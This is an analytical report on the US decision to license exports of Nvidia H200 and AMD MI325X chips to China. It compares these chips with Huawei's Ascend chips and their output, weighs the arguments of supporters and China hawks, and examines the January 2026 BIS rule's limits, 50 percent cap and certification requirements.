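Most of the B300 figures come from Nvidia's specifications for an eight-chip server, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia's page for its 72-chip rack. Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth and link speed targets in the autumn of 2026, according to *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026). *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus, reports that memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and link speed from 3.6 to 3, while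 arithmetic speed stayed the same.

Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H200 in FP8, a wider gap than the one between the H200 and the H20. It has about four times the H200's BF16 speed and memory bandwidth. The B300 has 2.3 times the H200's arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth.

Unlike Hopper chips, Blackwell and Rubin chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. This raises the B300's TPP to 54,000, or 3.4 times the H200's. The Institute for Progress cautions that TPP can be misleading here, because it counts a fast 4-bit calculation as equivalent to a slower, more exact one. In December 2025, the institute knew of no leading developer that had trained a large model using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed.

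A buyer who can get enough chips may care more about cost than the speed of each chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that an H200 cluster for FP8 training would cost about 50 percent more than a B300 cluster of equal computing power, and that the two chips offered similar memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia had advertised a Blackwell system as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The think tank attributed most of that gap to how Nvidia ran the test. Nvidia gave Blackwell the benefit of 4-bit numbers, spread the H200s over poorly connected servers, and compared performance per chip even though the H200 was cheaper. After correcting for these choices, the think tank put Blackwell's advantage at 1.7 times. Industry experts told it that the H200 would still be 2.5 to 5 times worse value than Blackwell for large models that need many tightly linked chips.

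These estimates predate Rubin, which Nvidia projects will train certain large models with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell and run inference at a tenth of the cost. The earlier claim of 30 times is a reason to discount such projections, but the H200's cost penalty against the newest chips is surely higher than it was in December 2025.

### "Second-best chip" and "old chip"

People have called the H200 both Nvidia's second-best chip and an old one, and there is a case for each. It was second-best if chips are ranked by generation. When Trump announced the decision, Blackwell was the newest generation on sale, Hopper came next, and the H200 was the best Hopper chip. It would come lower if individual models were ranked, since the B200 and B300 both outperform it.

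The H200's computing power is old, matching that of the H100 from 2022. Nvidia released the H200 in 2024 with better memory, of the same type that Blackwell chips use. But companies were still relying on chips of this age for their most demanding work. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters consisted mainly of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute also found that developers had used recent chip generations to train leading models for about four years on average, which suggested that Hopper chips would stay useful for such training throughout 2026.

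The H200 is a Hopper chip, and with Rubin in production, Hopper is now Nvidia's third-best generation, so it has become more accurate to call the H200 old. But it would still be 6.7 times as fast at training as the H20, the alternative that Chinese companies could legally buy from Nvidia.

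## The dispute between supporters and China hawks

Supporters and opponents of the H200 sales both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and neither side proposed selling China the newest chips. They disagreed about the effects of selling an older chip. Supporters expected the sales to take business from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's products, while opponents expected them to add to China's computing power without holding Huawei back.

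David Sacks took the supporters' position in July 2025, when he said the United States should keep its best chips from China but compete with Huawei for market share (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). In December he defended the H200 sales by calling the chip a "lagging" technology (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

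The China hawks who opposed the sales did not all belong to one party. Chris McGuire, a critic at the Council on Foreign Relations, had worked at the National Security Council under Biden and at the State Department in the first months of Trump's second term, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already objected to the H20 deal in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, which asked why a country that was winning the race would give its main adversary what it needed to catch up.

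### Huawei's chips

Bloomberg reported that Trump had concluded Huawei's AI systems were already comparable. Whether he was right depends on whether one compares single chips, whole systems or a year's production.

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slow memory and is meant for processing prompts. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for generating answers.

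| | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,832 | about 12,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 54,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The figures for the 950 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Those for the 910C are calculated from a comparison by the Institute for Progress, which says the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

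The Ascend 950 has about half the H200's arithmetic speed. Since the H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100 of 2022, Epoch puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia. The gap may be wider in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, the Council on Foreign Relations reported, although its total processing performance is about 76 percent as high. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, will be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, according to the company's published plans.

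Huawei's new chip, the 950, is slower than its older 910C. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950's are about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature. A large piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, so smaller ones leave Huawei with more working chips.

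The 950DT does much better on memory. Epoch assumes it sells for about $20,000, and Chinese buyers were reportedly offered the H200 at $27,000. At those prices, the 950DT provides about 12 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar than the H200, but about a third less arithmetic performance. On paper, then, Huawei has a fair substitute for the H200 for generating chatbot answers, but not for training models.

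### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoD

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 had impressed Trump's officials. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, according to Global Neighbours. Together they match about 128 Blackwell chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 contains 72. By this count CloudMatrix is almost 1.8 times as powerful as the NVL72, so the officials who called the two systems equal were, if anything, understating the performance of Huawei's.

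Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best with large systems. They suit "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many sub-networks and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the sub-networks over hundreds of chips leaves each chip less to store and run, which partly makes up for the weakness of the individual chips.

Huawei plans a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for late 2026. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system, for a total of 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data traveling between distant chips must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises one terabyte per second per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how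 well the whole system performs.

Chinese companies' attempts to train models on domestic chips provide some evidence of how good those chips are. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, has since claimed to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese hardware is already good enough for serious training, at least for a company willing to tolerate the difficulties.

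Comparing one system with another also makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because the number of chips in a system is a design choice. A customer who needs more than one NVL72 can buy a second, but Huawei's customers are more likely to run into a shortage of chips.

### Annual output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Measured by TPP, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s (or H200s, which have the same TPP), and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's range. Epoch estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's chips will be 910Cs, while White House officials had believed that Huawei could make a few million of them in 2026.

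Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
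|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. In that year, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Nvidia's output is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch expects the ratio to fall to about 100 in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

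The estimate for later years seems less favorable to the hawks. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now.

Trump was thus right about the peak speed of one Huawei system but wrong about Huawei's chips and output. Output matters most for the export decision, because a Chinese company that cannot get a CloudMatrix does not benefit from its speed. At the end of 2026, Huawei's own AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

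### Would sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

If the H200 took customers from Huawei, as Sacks hoped, Huawei would have less money to develop better chips, an effect that export controls had not had.

The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei could already sell everything it made. If Alibaba bought H200s instead of Ascends, another Chinese company would buy the Ascends, and China would have both. The institute also expected Beijing to guarantee Huawei a market by telling state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy Chinese chips. It cited a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and saw no reason why H200 sales would change those plans.

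Huawei's orders fit this account. In May 2026 the company expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chinese factories could barely keep up. As long as memory limits production, losing some orders would shorten Huawei's waiting list without reducing the number of chips it makes.

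The supporters' argument is stronger over a longer period. A memory factory takes years to pay for itself, and investors would hesitate to build one if they expected cheap, superior Nvidia chips to be on sale when it opened. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the H20 ban, argued that export controls had sped up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. But H200 sales would deter Chinese investors only if they believed Nvidia would be allowed to sell freely. They had little reason to believe this, because Beijing limited H200 imports and Washington could withdraw the licenses. Sacks himself said within days of the announcement that China was rejecting the chips to prop up Huawei.

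### Developers and Nvidia's software

Huang defended the sales mainly as a way to win China's developers. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero by October 2025. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

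In the same conversation, *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei chips first. Patel objected that DeepSeek's models could run on any company's chips and asked why that would stop. Huang answered that DeepSeek might optimize a model for Huawei's design, and American hardware would then run it less well. DeepSeek gives its models away, so people worldwide who wanted the best performance from them would have a reason to buy Huawei chips.

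AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find faults and bottlenecks in its software, CUDA. Nvidia fixes them and designs its next chips accordingly, which attracts more AI companies. Epoch AI, whose production estimates are among the best evidence against the supporters, thinks the same cycle could start for Huawei. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind CUDA, but export controls push more work onto its Ascend chips, and Chinese developers who are short of computing power have a strong incentive to make them run well.

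The Institute for Progress considered this scenario plausible but thought it was too late to prevent. Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, so it would presumably do so again whether or not H200s were on sale. Good software would also be of limited use to Huawei without enough chips to run it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, called it an "illusion" that chip sales could trap China inside the American technology ecosystem.

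Chinese developers can also keep using CUDA by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, which US rules allow and where Washington can cut off access. Epoch AI expected them to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. This weakens the case for selling H200s to keep developers on CUDA, though renting is a poor substitute for a company that needs tens of thousands of chips in China.

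Huang identified a real drawback of export controls in his argument about software. His claim that H200 sales would remove it was less convincing, because they would do so only if the Chinese government were willing to let its companies depend on Nvidia.

### Revenue for research

Chip companies pay for new designs out of sales of existing ones. In May 2025, writing about the H20, ITIF argued that the US market alone was too small to support globally competitive technology companies, and that they needed foreign sales to pay for their next generation of products.

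By Nvidia's standards in 2026, the revenue from selling H200s to China is small. A million chips at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, before subtracting the government's 25 percent. That is less than 3 percent of the $1 trillion or more in Blackwell and Rubin sales that Huang, in March 2026, expected through 2027. Actual sales to China were far lower. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

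Newly made H200s might not have raised Nvidia's revenue at all. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a second report from the Institute for Progress, looked at the factories that Nvidia's chips share. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM and a Blackwell B200 needs eight of the same type. If no more stacks are available, 100,000 H200s for China use up the memory for 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would have had 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s:

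(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7

Here 4,500 and 1,979 are the two chips' speeds on 8-bit numbers. The H200s would sell for $2.7 billion. The 75,000 Blackwells would sell for $3 billion at $40,000 each, which is Epoch's price for the newer B300, though B200s probably sell for a little less. Nvidia would earn roughly the same either way, but American customers would wait longer for better chips if it made the H200s.

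The revenue argument is much stronger for selling H200s that Nvidia had already made than for restarting production. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, worth some $19 billion at the Chinese price, when most buyers wanted Blackwell. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling this stock to China would take chips from Americans.

### How much computing power the sales could add

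The hawks' main argument was that the United States leads in AI because it has more computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), written before the H200 was under discussion, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and said the real US advantage was the total number and quality of its chips. The Carnegie Endowment explained why this advantage tends to grow. Developers use chips to serve customers and test new ideas as well as to train models, so a company with more chips has better products, earns more and can buy still more chips. Carnegie concluded that what mattered most was whether Nvidia sold a few hundred thousand H200s or several million.

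The earliest estimates assumed exports of several million H200s. The Institute for Progress adapted the scenarios for a cut-down Blackwell chip in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues. The institute kept Chinese buyers' spending the same, assumed that a dollar spent on H200s bought 70 percent as much training power as a dollar spent on B300s, and included Chinese subsidies of up to $15 billion. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would. The higher figure assumes that American companies make full use of Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Unlimited H200 exports would shrink the lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times.

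The Council on Foreign Relations assumed sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, and used a deliberately high estimate of Huawei's production. Even so, China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four big Chinese companies split the first 3 million chips equally, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. The council also warned that China would have enough chips to build data centers abroad and compete with American cloud companies there.

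In January 2026 the new BIS rule limited exports of each type of chip to half the number sold for use in the United States, and estimates fell to about a million. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated a limit equivalent to 890,000 H200s. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* rounded the limit to a million. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), started from 900,000 and expected the limit to rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first, as Americans bought more H200s. CNAS expected hardly any increase, because Americans had moved on to Blackwell chips.

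| Estimate | H200s sold to China | Chinese output in 2026, in H200 equivalents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 3 million in 2026 | High estimate: 2 million Huawei chips | More than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 times Chinese output |
| McGuire | 1 million | about 400,000 (implied) | 2.5 times Chinese output |
| IFP, March 2026 | up to 1 million | about 250,000 (implied) | about 4 times Chinese output |

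The last three rows use nearly the same number of H200s but give quite different results because their forecasts of China's own production differ.

### Reworking the CNAS estimate

CNAS published all its inputs, so readers can test how changing them affects the result. It estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and that 85 percent of them had gone to American users. Half of the American share is 850,000 chips, and including AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, brings the total to about 890,000.

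For Chinese output, CNAS averaged two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of a planned chip that CNAS treated as equal to the H100. A 910C has about 0.76 times the TPP of an H200:

SemiAnalysis: 300,000 × 0.76 = 228,000

Bloomberg: 600,000 × 0.76 + 100,000 = 556,000

Average: about 390,000

If only 75 percent of the H200s had gone to American users, the limit would be about 786,000 and the result would fall from 2.3 times Chinese output to 2.0. The forecast of Chinese production makes much more difference:

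| Chinese output in 2026 | H200 equivalents | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis forecast | 228,000 | 390 percent |
| CNAS average | 390,000 | 228 percent |
| Bloomberg forecast | 556,000 | 160 percent |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 (Huawei only) | 880,000 | 101 percent |

Based on the newest figure, a full quota of H200s would have doubled the computing power China gained in 2026. In January, CNAS had expected the quota to more than triple it. The result is similar for memory bandwidth, with 890,000 H200s adding roughly 110 percent to Huawei's output. Counting other Chinese chipmakers' output would lower these percentages further.

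These are percentages of a single year's new chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total computing power available to China, including chips rented abroad, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Adding 890,000 H200s would increase that total by about a third.

All of these estimates also assume that China buys every chip it is allowed to, which matters more than any disagreement over Huawei's output. The $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026 comes to about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each, or a tenth of what Huawei was making in a year.

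Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, based on Epoch's numbers. Adding H200s from stock to the Chinese side would cut the ratio to about 24 with 89,000 chips, 13 with 890,000, and about 6 with 3 million. These rough ratios leave out other chipmakers, and they favor Nvidia by counting 4-bit speed in full. Still, the United States would have kept a large lead at the legal limit. CNAS itself acknowledged that the lead would widen despite the exports if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed.

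But even a lead that remains large may have shrunk by half. Chinese companies would have used the extra chips, and Chinese AI developers say the chip shortage is their main obstacle. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the "buy" camp in China's debate over the H200 argued that refusing the most advanced chips would put Chinese AI at a serious disadvantage.

### Military use

Hawks also argued that the chips would reach the Chinese military. BIS required exporters to certify that no military user would have access, but CNAS argued that the line between civilian and military hardly exists in Chinese AI. It cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology finding that nearly three-quarters of the companies and institutions that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership ties. Chinese law also obliges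 companies to assist the military and security services. McGuire added that likely buyers included Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

China's military could benefit from H200s without owning any. It could rent them from a cloud company or use a model that a commercial developer had trained on them. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concluded that exporters could not realistically control who used the chips or for what, and that sales would therefore contribute to military AI.

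This evidence makes it likely that the military would get some benefit, but gives little indication of how much. The military could probably obtain chips without any legal sales. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. If the military wants a few thousand chips for targeting software or war games, it can find them in a supply of that size. H200 sales would make more difference to the general quality of Chinese AI models, which the military could then adapt. The military argument, like the argument about total computing power, therefore depends largely on how many chips China gets.

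### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

The hawks were right about the quality of Huawei's chips. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations used Huawei's published plans to predict that the company's 2026 chips would have less processing power than its 910C, and they do. The council also predicted that Huawei would produce no more than about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is consistent with Epoch's later estimate.

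Forecasters did worse on the number of chips. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. The council's extreme case of 800,000 matched Epoch's estimate of actual production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) correctly named HBM as the bottleneck, but the stockpiled and smuggled memory was enough for more chips than most people expected. For 2026, Epoch's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between the council's main forecast of 1 million and its high forecast of 2 million. Huawei's share stayed small mainly because Nvidia's chips improved so much. The White House predicted the direction of Huawei's production better than most hawks did, but its figure of a few million 910Cs was several times too high.

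The hawks were also right that Chinese companies would want the H200. The Institute for Progress had expected them to buy more than 2 million within a year if nothing prevented it, and by January 2026 they had reportedly ordered that many. But the institute had also written that Beijing had not restricted chips like the H200, and the forecasts of a much smaller American lead depended on that staying true. The Council on Foreign Relations thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but when Washington offered the H200, Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports of it too.

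Sacks's doubts in December 2025 proved better founded than his original plan. Huawei's sales grew, and in November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne.

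## The January 2026 license rule

The forecasts that China could buy roughly 900,000 H200s were based on a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, just over five weeks after Trump's post. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. BIS issued it as a final rule without first asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows.

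The rule did not permit any sales by itself. An exporter that meets every condition gets a review on the merits, but BIS and the other departments can refuse the license. If the exporter leaves out the required certifications and does not promise to supply them before exporting the chips, the presumption of denial still applies.

### The two limits

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD lists the MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 20,919 (2,614.9 × 8).

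| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | under 21,000 | under 6,500 | |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | passes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | passes |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 8,000 | fails both |

The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that number to let the chip through. Trump had promised AMD "the same approach" without naming a product, and the rule extended it to the MI325X. The H200 is further below the limits, since a chip could be almost a third faster, with 35 percent more memory bandwidth, and still pass.

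BIS wrote in its summary of the rule that the policy covers chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The amended regulation does not repeat that date, but its limit on quantities makes it pointless for Nvidia to design a chip only for China, because the number of chips it may sell there depends on how many of them Americans have bought.

The 2022 and 2023 controls did not cover memory speed. BIS now defines it to include all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, whether they are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package or ordinary graphics memory beside it. A designer therefore cannot get under the limit by moving some memory out of the package. Traffic to memory that the processor reaches over its links to other chips can count as link speed instead. Exporters must report link speed, but the rule does not limit it.

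### Why the chips must pass through the United States

BIS relaxed its policy only for exports, meaning shipments from the United States. Re-exports of the same chips to China from another country, and transfers from one party to another within China, still face a presumption of denial.

TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. Sending the chips straight from there to China would be a re-export, which does not qualify for case-by-case review. To qualify, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, have a laboratory test them there and then export them to China. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that foreign-made chips would presumably owe the new 25 percent tariff when they entered the country for testing.

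BIS did not explain in the rule why it excluded re-exports. Routing the chips through the United States gives US customs officers and a US laboratory access to every chip before it goes to China, and creates an import that the government can tax.

A Chinese company also needs a new license to pass its H200s on to another company in China, and its application faces a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center outside China, so Alibaba could get permission for H200s in Hangzhou more easily than in Kuala Lumpur. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for chips meant for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

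### Showing that Americans come first

Suppose Nvidia wants to send 100,000 H200s to a Chinese company that runs its own chatbots and rents out computing power. Nvidia applies through BIS's online system. It states how many H200s it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States and gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory size and peak power consumption. If any of these specifications have changed since the chip's launch, Nvidia has to explain why. BIS can check most of this against datasheets and Nvidia's sales records.

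Nvidia must certify, with supporting data, that a sale to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. This covers orders for all Nvidia chips made with advanced manufacturing processes, including Blackwell chips.

BIS can learn of broken promises from American customers, who have reason to complain if their orders are delayed. But the rule allows for "normal lead times" without defining them. If Blackwell buyers already wait nine months, Nvidia could argue that nine months is normal and that a sale to China has delayed nobody.

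The promise about foundry capacity is harder to check. Nvidia has to show that making chips for China will not use capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans. (A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips that other companies design.) To check this, BIS would need to know what the foundry would have made instead, and its main sources would be Nvidia and TSMC.

Both promises are easy to keep for H200s that Nvidia already has in stock. They would matter more if Nvidia restarted production, because new H200s would compete with Blackwell chips for HBM. But HBM comes from memory manufacturers, and the rule mentions only foundries, so an exporter could truthfully certify that it had diverted no foundry capacity while using HBM that Blackwell chips needed. The promise not to delay American orders would still apply, but enforcing it would require tracing a late order to the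 HBM shortage.

### The 50 percent cap

The rule also limits how many chips can go to China. Nvidia has to give BIS evidence that:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped for use in the United States

The US total covers only the product that the exporter wants to sell, from its launch to the date of the application. Both sides of the comparison use the same chip, so the TPP cancels out and the cap for a single product is one chip for China for every two in the United States.

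CNAS estimates that Americans had received 1.7 million H200s, so Nvidia's export cap would be 850,000. If Nvidia had already exported 780,000, it could not get a license for another 100,000, because the total of 880,000 would exceed the cap. Americans would first have to buy another 60,000.

Because the count starts at the chip's launch, the whole allowance was available on the rule's first day. It does not reset each year, and it stops growing when Americans stop buying the chip. Nvidia's allowance was large because American companies had bought many H200s in 2024 and 2025. AMD had sold far fewer MI325Xs, and CNAS's figures imply an allowance of about 30,000 chips. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no US sales and therefore no allowance.

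Only chips for use in the United States count, so H200s that Microsoft installs in Ireland are excluded. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and may not know where they all end up. BIS can audit Nvidia's sales records, but the locations of some chips would be estimates.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts toward the Chinese side. The regulation refers to chips "exported", and chips leave the country months after BIS approves a license, if they leave at all. If BIS received ten applications for 100,000 H200s each before Nvidia had shipped any, each would be well within the allowance of 850,000, but together they would exceed it by 150,000. BIS could keep a running total of approvals, but the rule does not require it to.

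The cap seems to apply to a single running total across all licenses, because BIS's own explanation of the rule refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau". Covington described the cap as applying to chips exported "under the license", which could mean that each new license starts a new count, but a cap of that kind would hardly limit exports.

### Did the cap limit sales?

License records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 allow a partial test. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that companies had sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China. The approvals, dated December 2025 to May 2026, covered about a quarter of those chips.

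The approved total is close to the combined limit of 890,000 that CNAS had calculated for Nvidia and AMD. This looks like a coincidence, because the cap applies to each product separately. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post, reports that almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's. If they were all H200s, BIS had approved about 68 percent of Nvidia's estimated allowance.

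The remaining 300,000 or so were AMD's. If they were all MI325Xs, BIS approved about ten times as many as the cap would allow, based on CNAS's estimate of US sales. But many may have been MI308s, a weaker chip that AMD had been licensed to export to China since the summer of 2025. The totals alone therefore do not show that BIS exceeded the cap.

Actual exports were not close to the cap. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

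The cap would have limited sales even if BIS had been willing to approve every application. Even with generous assumptions about American purchases, 3.4 million chips is several times the limit. The licenses seem to have set tighter limits for individual buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, a limit that does not appear in the rule. The House records show 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, though that figure may include AMD chips.

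### Checking the customer

Nvidia also has to confirm that the 100,000 chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party to the sale may be under US blocking sanctions or on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations it considers a security risk. These barred parties may not use the chips remotely either.

BIS can easily check names against its own lists, but the rule does not mention the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, and a company on that list can still qualify. Inquisitr reported that BIS had approved chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the list's 2026 edition. The Defense Department added some of the approved buyers only after they had their licenses. Its list serves a different purpose from those BIS uses, so this does not prove that BIS broke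 its own rule. Still, one department was clearing sales to companies that another department, which takes part in reviewing export licenses, has linked to the Chinese military.

Because the buyer in the example rents out computing power, Nvidia has more to collect:

- a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, meaning how it finds out who is renting its chips and keeps barred parties out
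- a list of intended remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or belonging to companies based there
- confirmation that the buyer will not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips
- confirmation that the buyer will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone whom the license does not cover, unless BIS agrees
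- a description of the physical security where the chips will be.

BIS can compare a list of remote users with intelligence reports. But a large cloud company gains and loses customers every day, and the rule sets no schedule for updating the list. A barred user could also rent through a company with a clean record.

The condition on weights is surprisingly strict. Read literally, it would require Alibaba, which publishes models that anyone can download, to get BIS's permission before publishing one trained on licensed H200s. BIS would have trouble detecting a violation, because the weights carry no reliable trace of the chips that produced them, and a company with H200s, older Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends could attribute a model to any of them.

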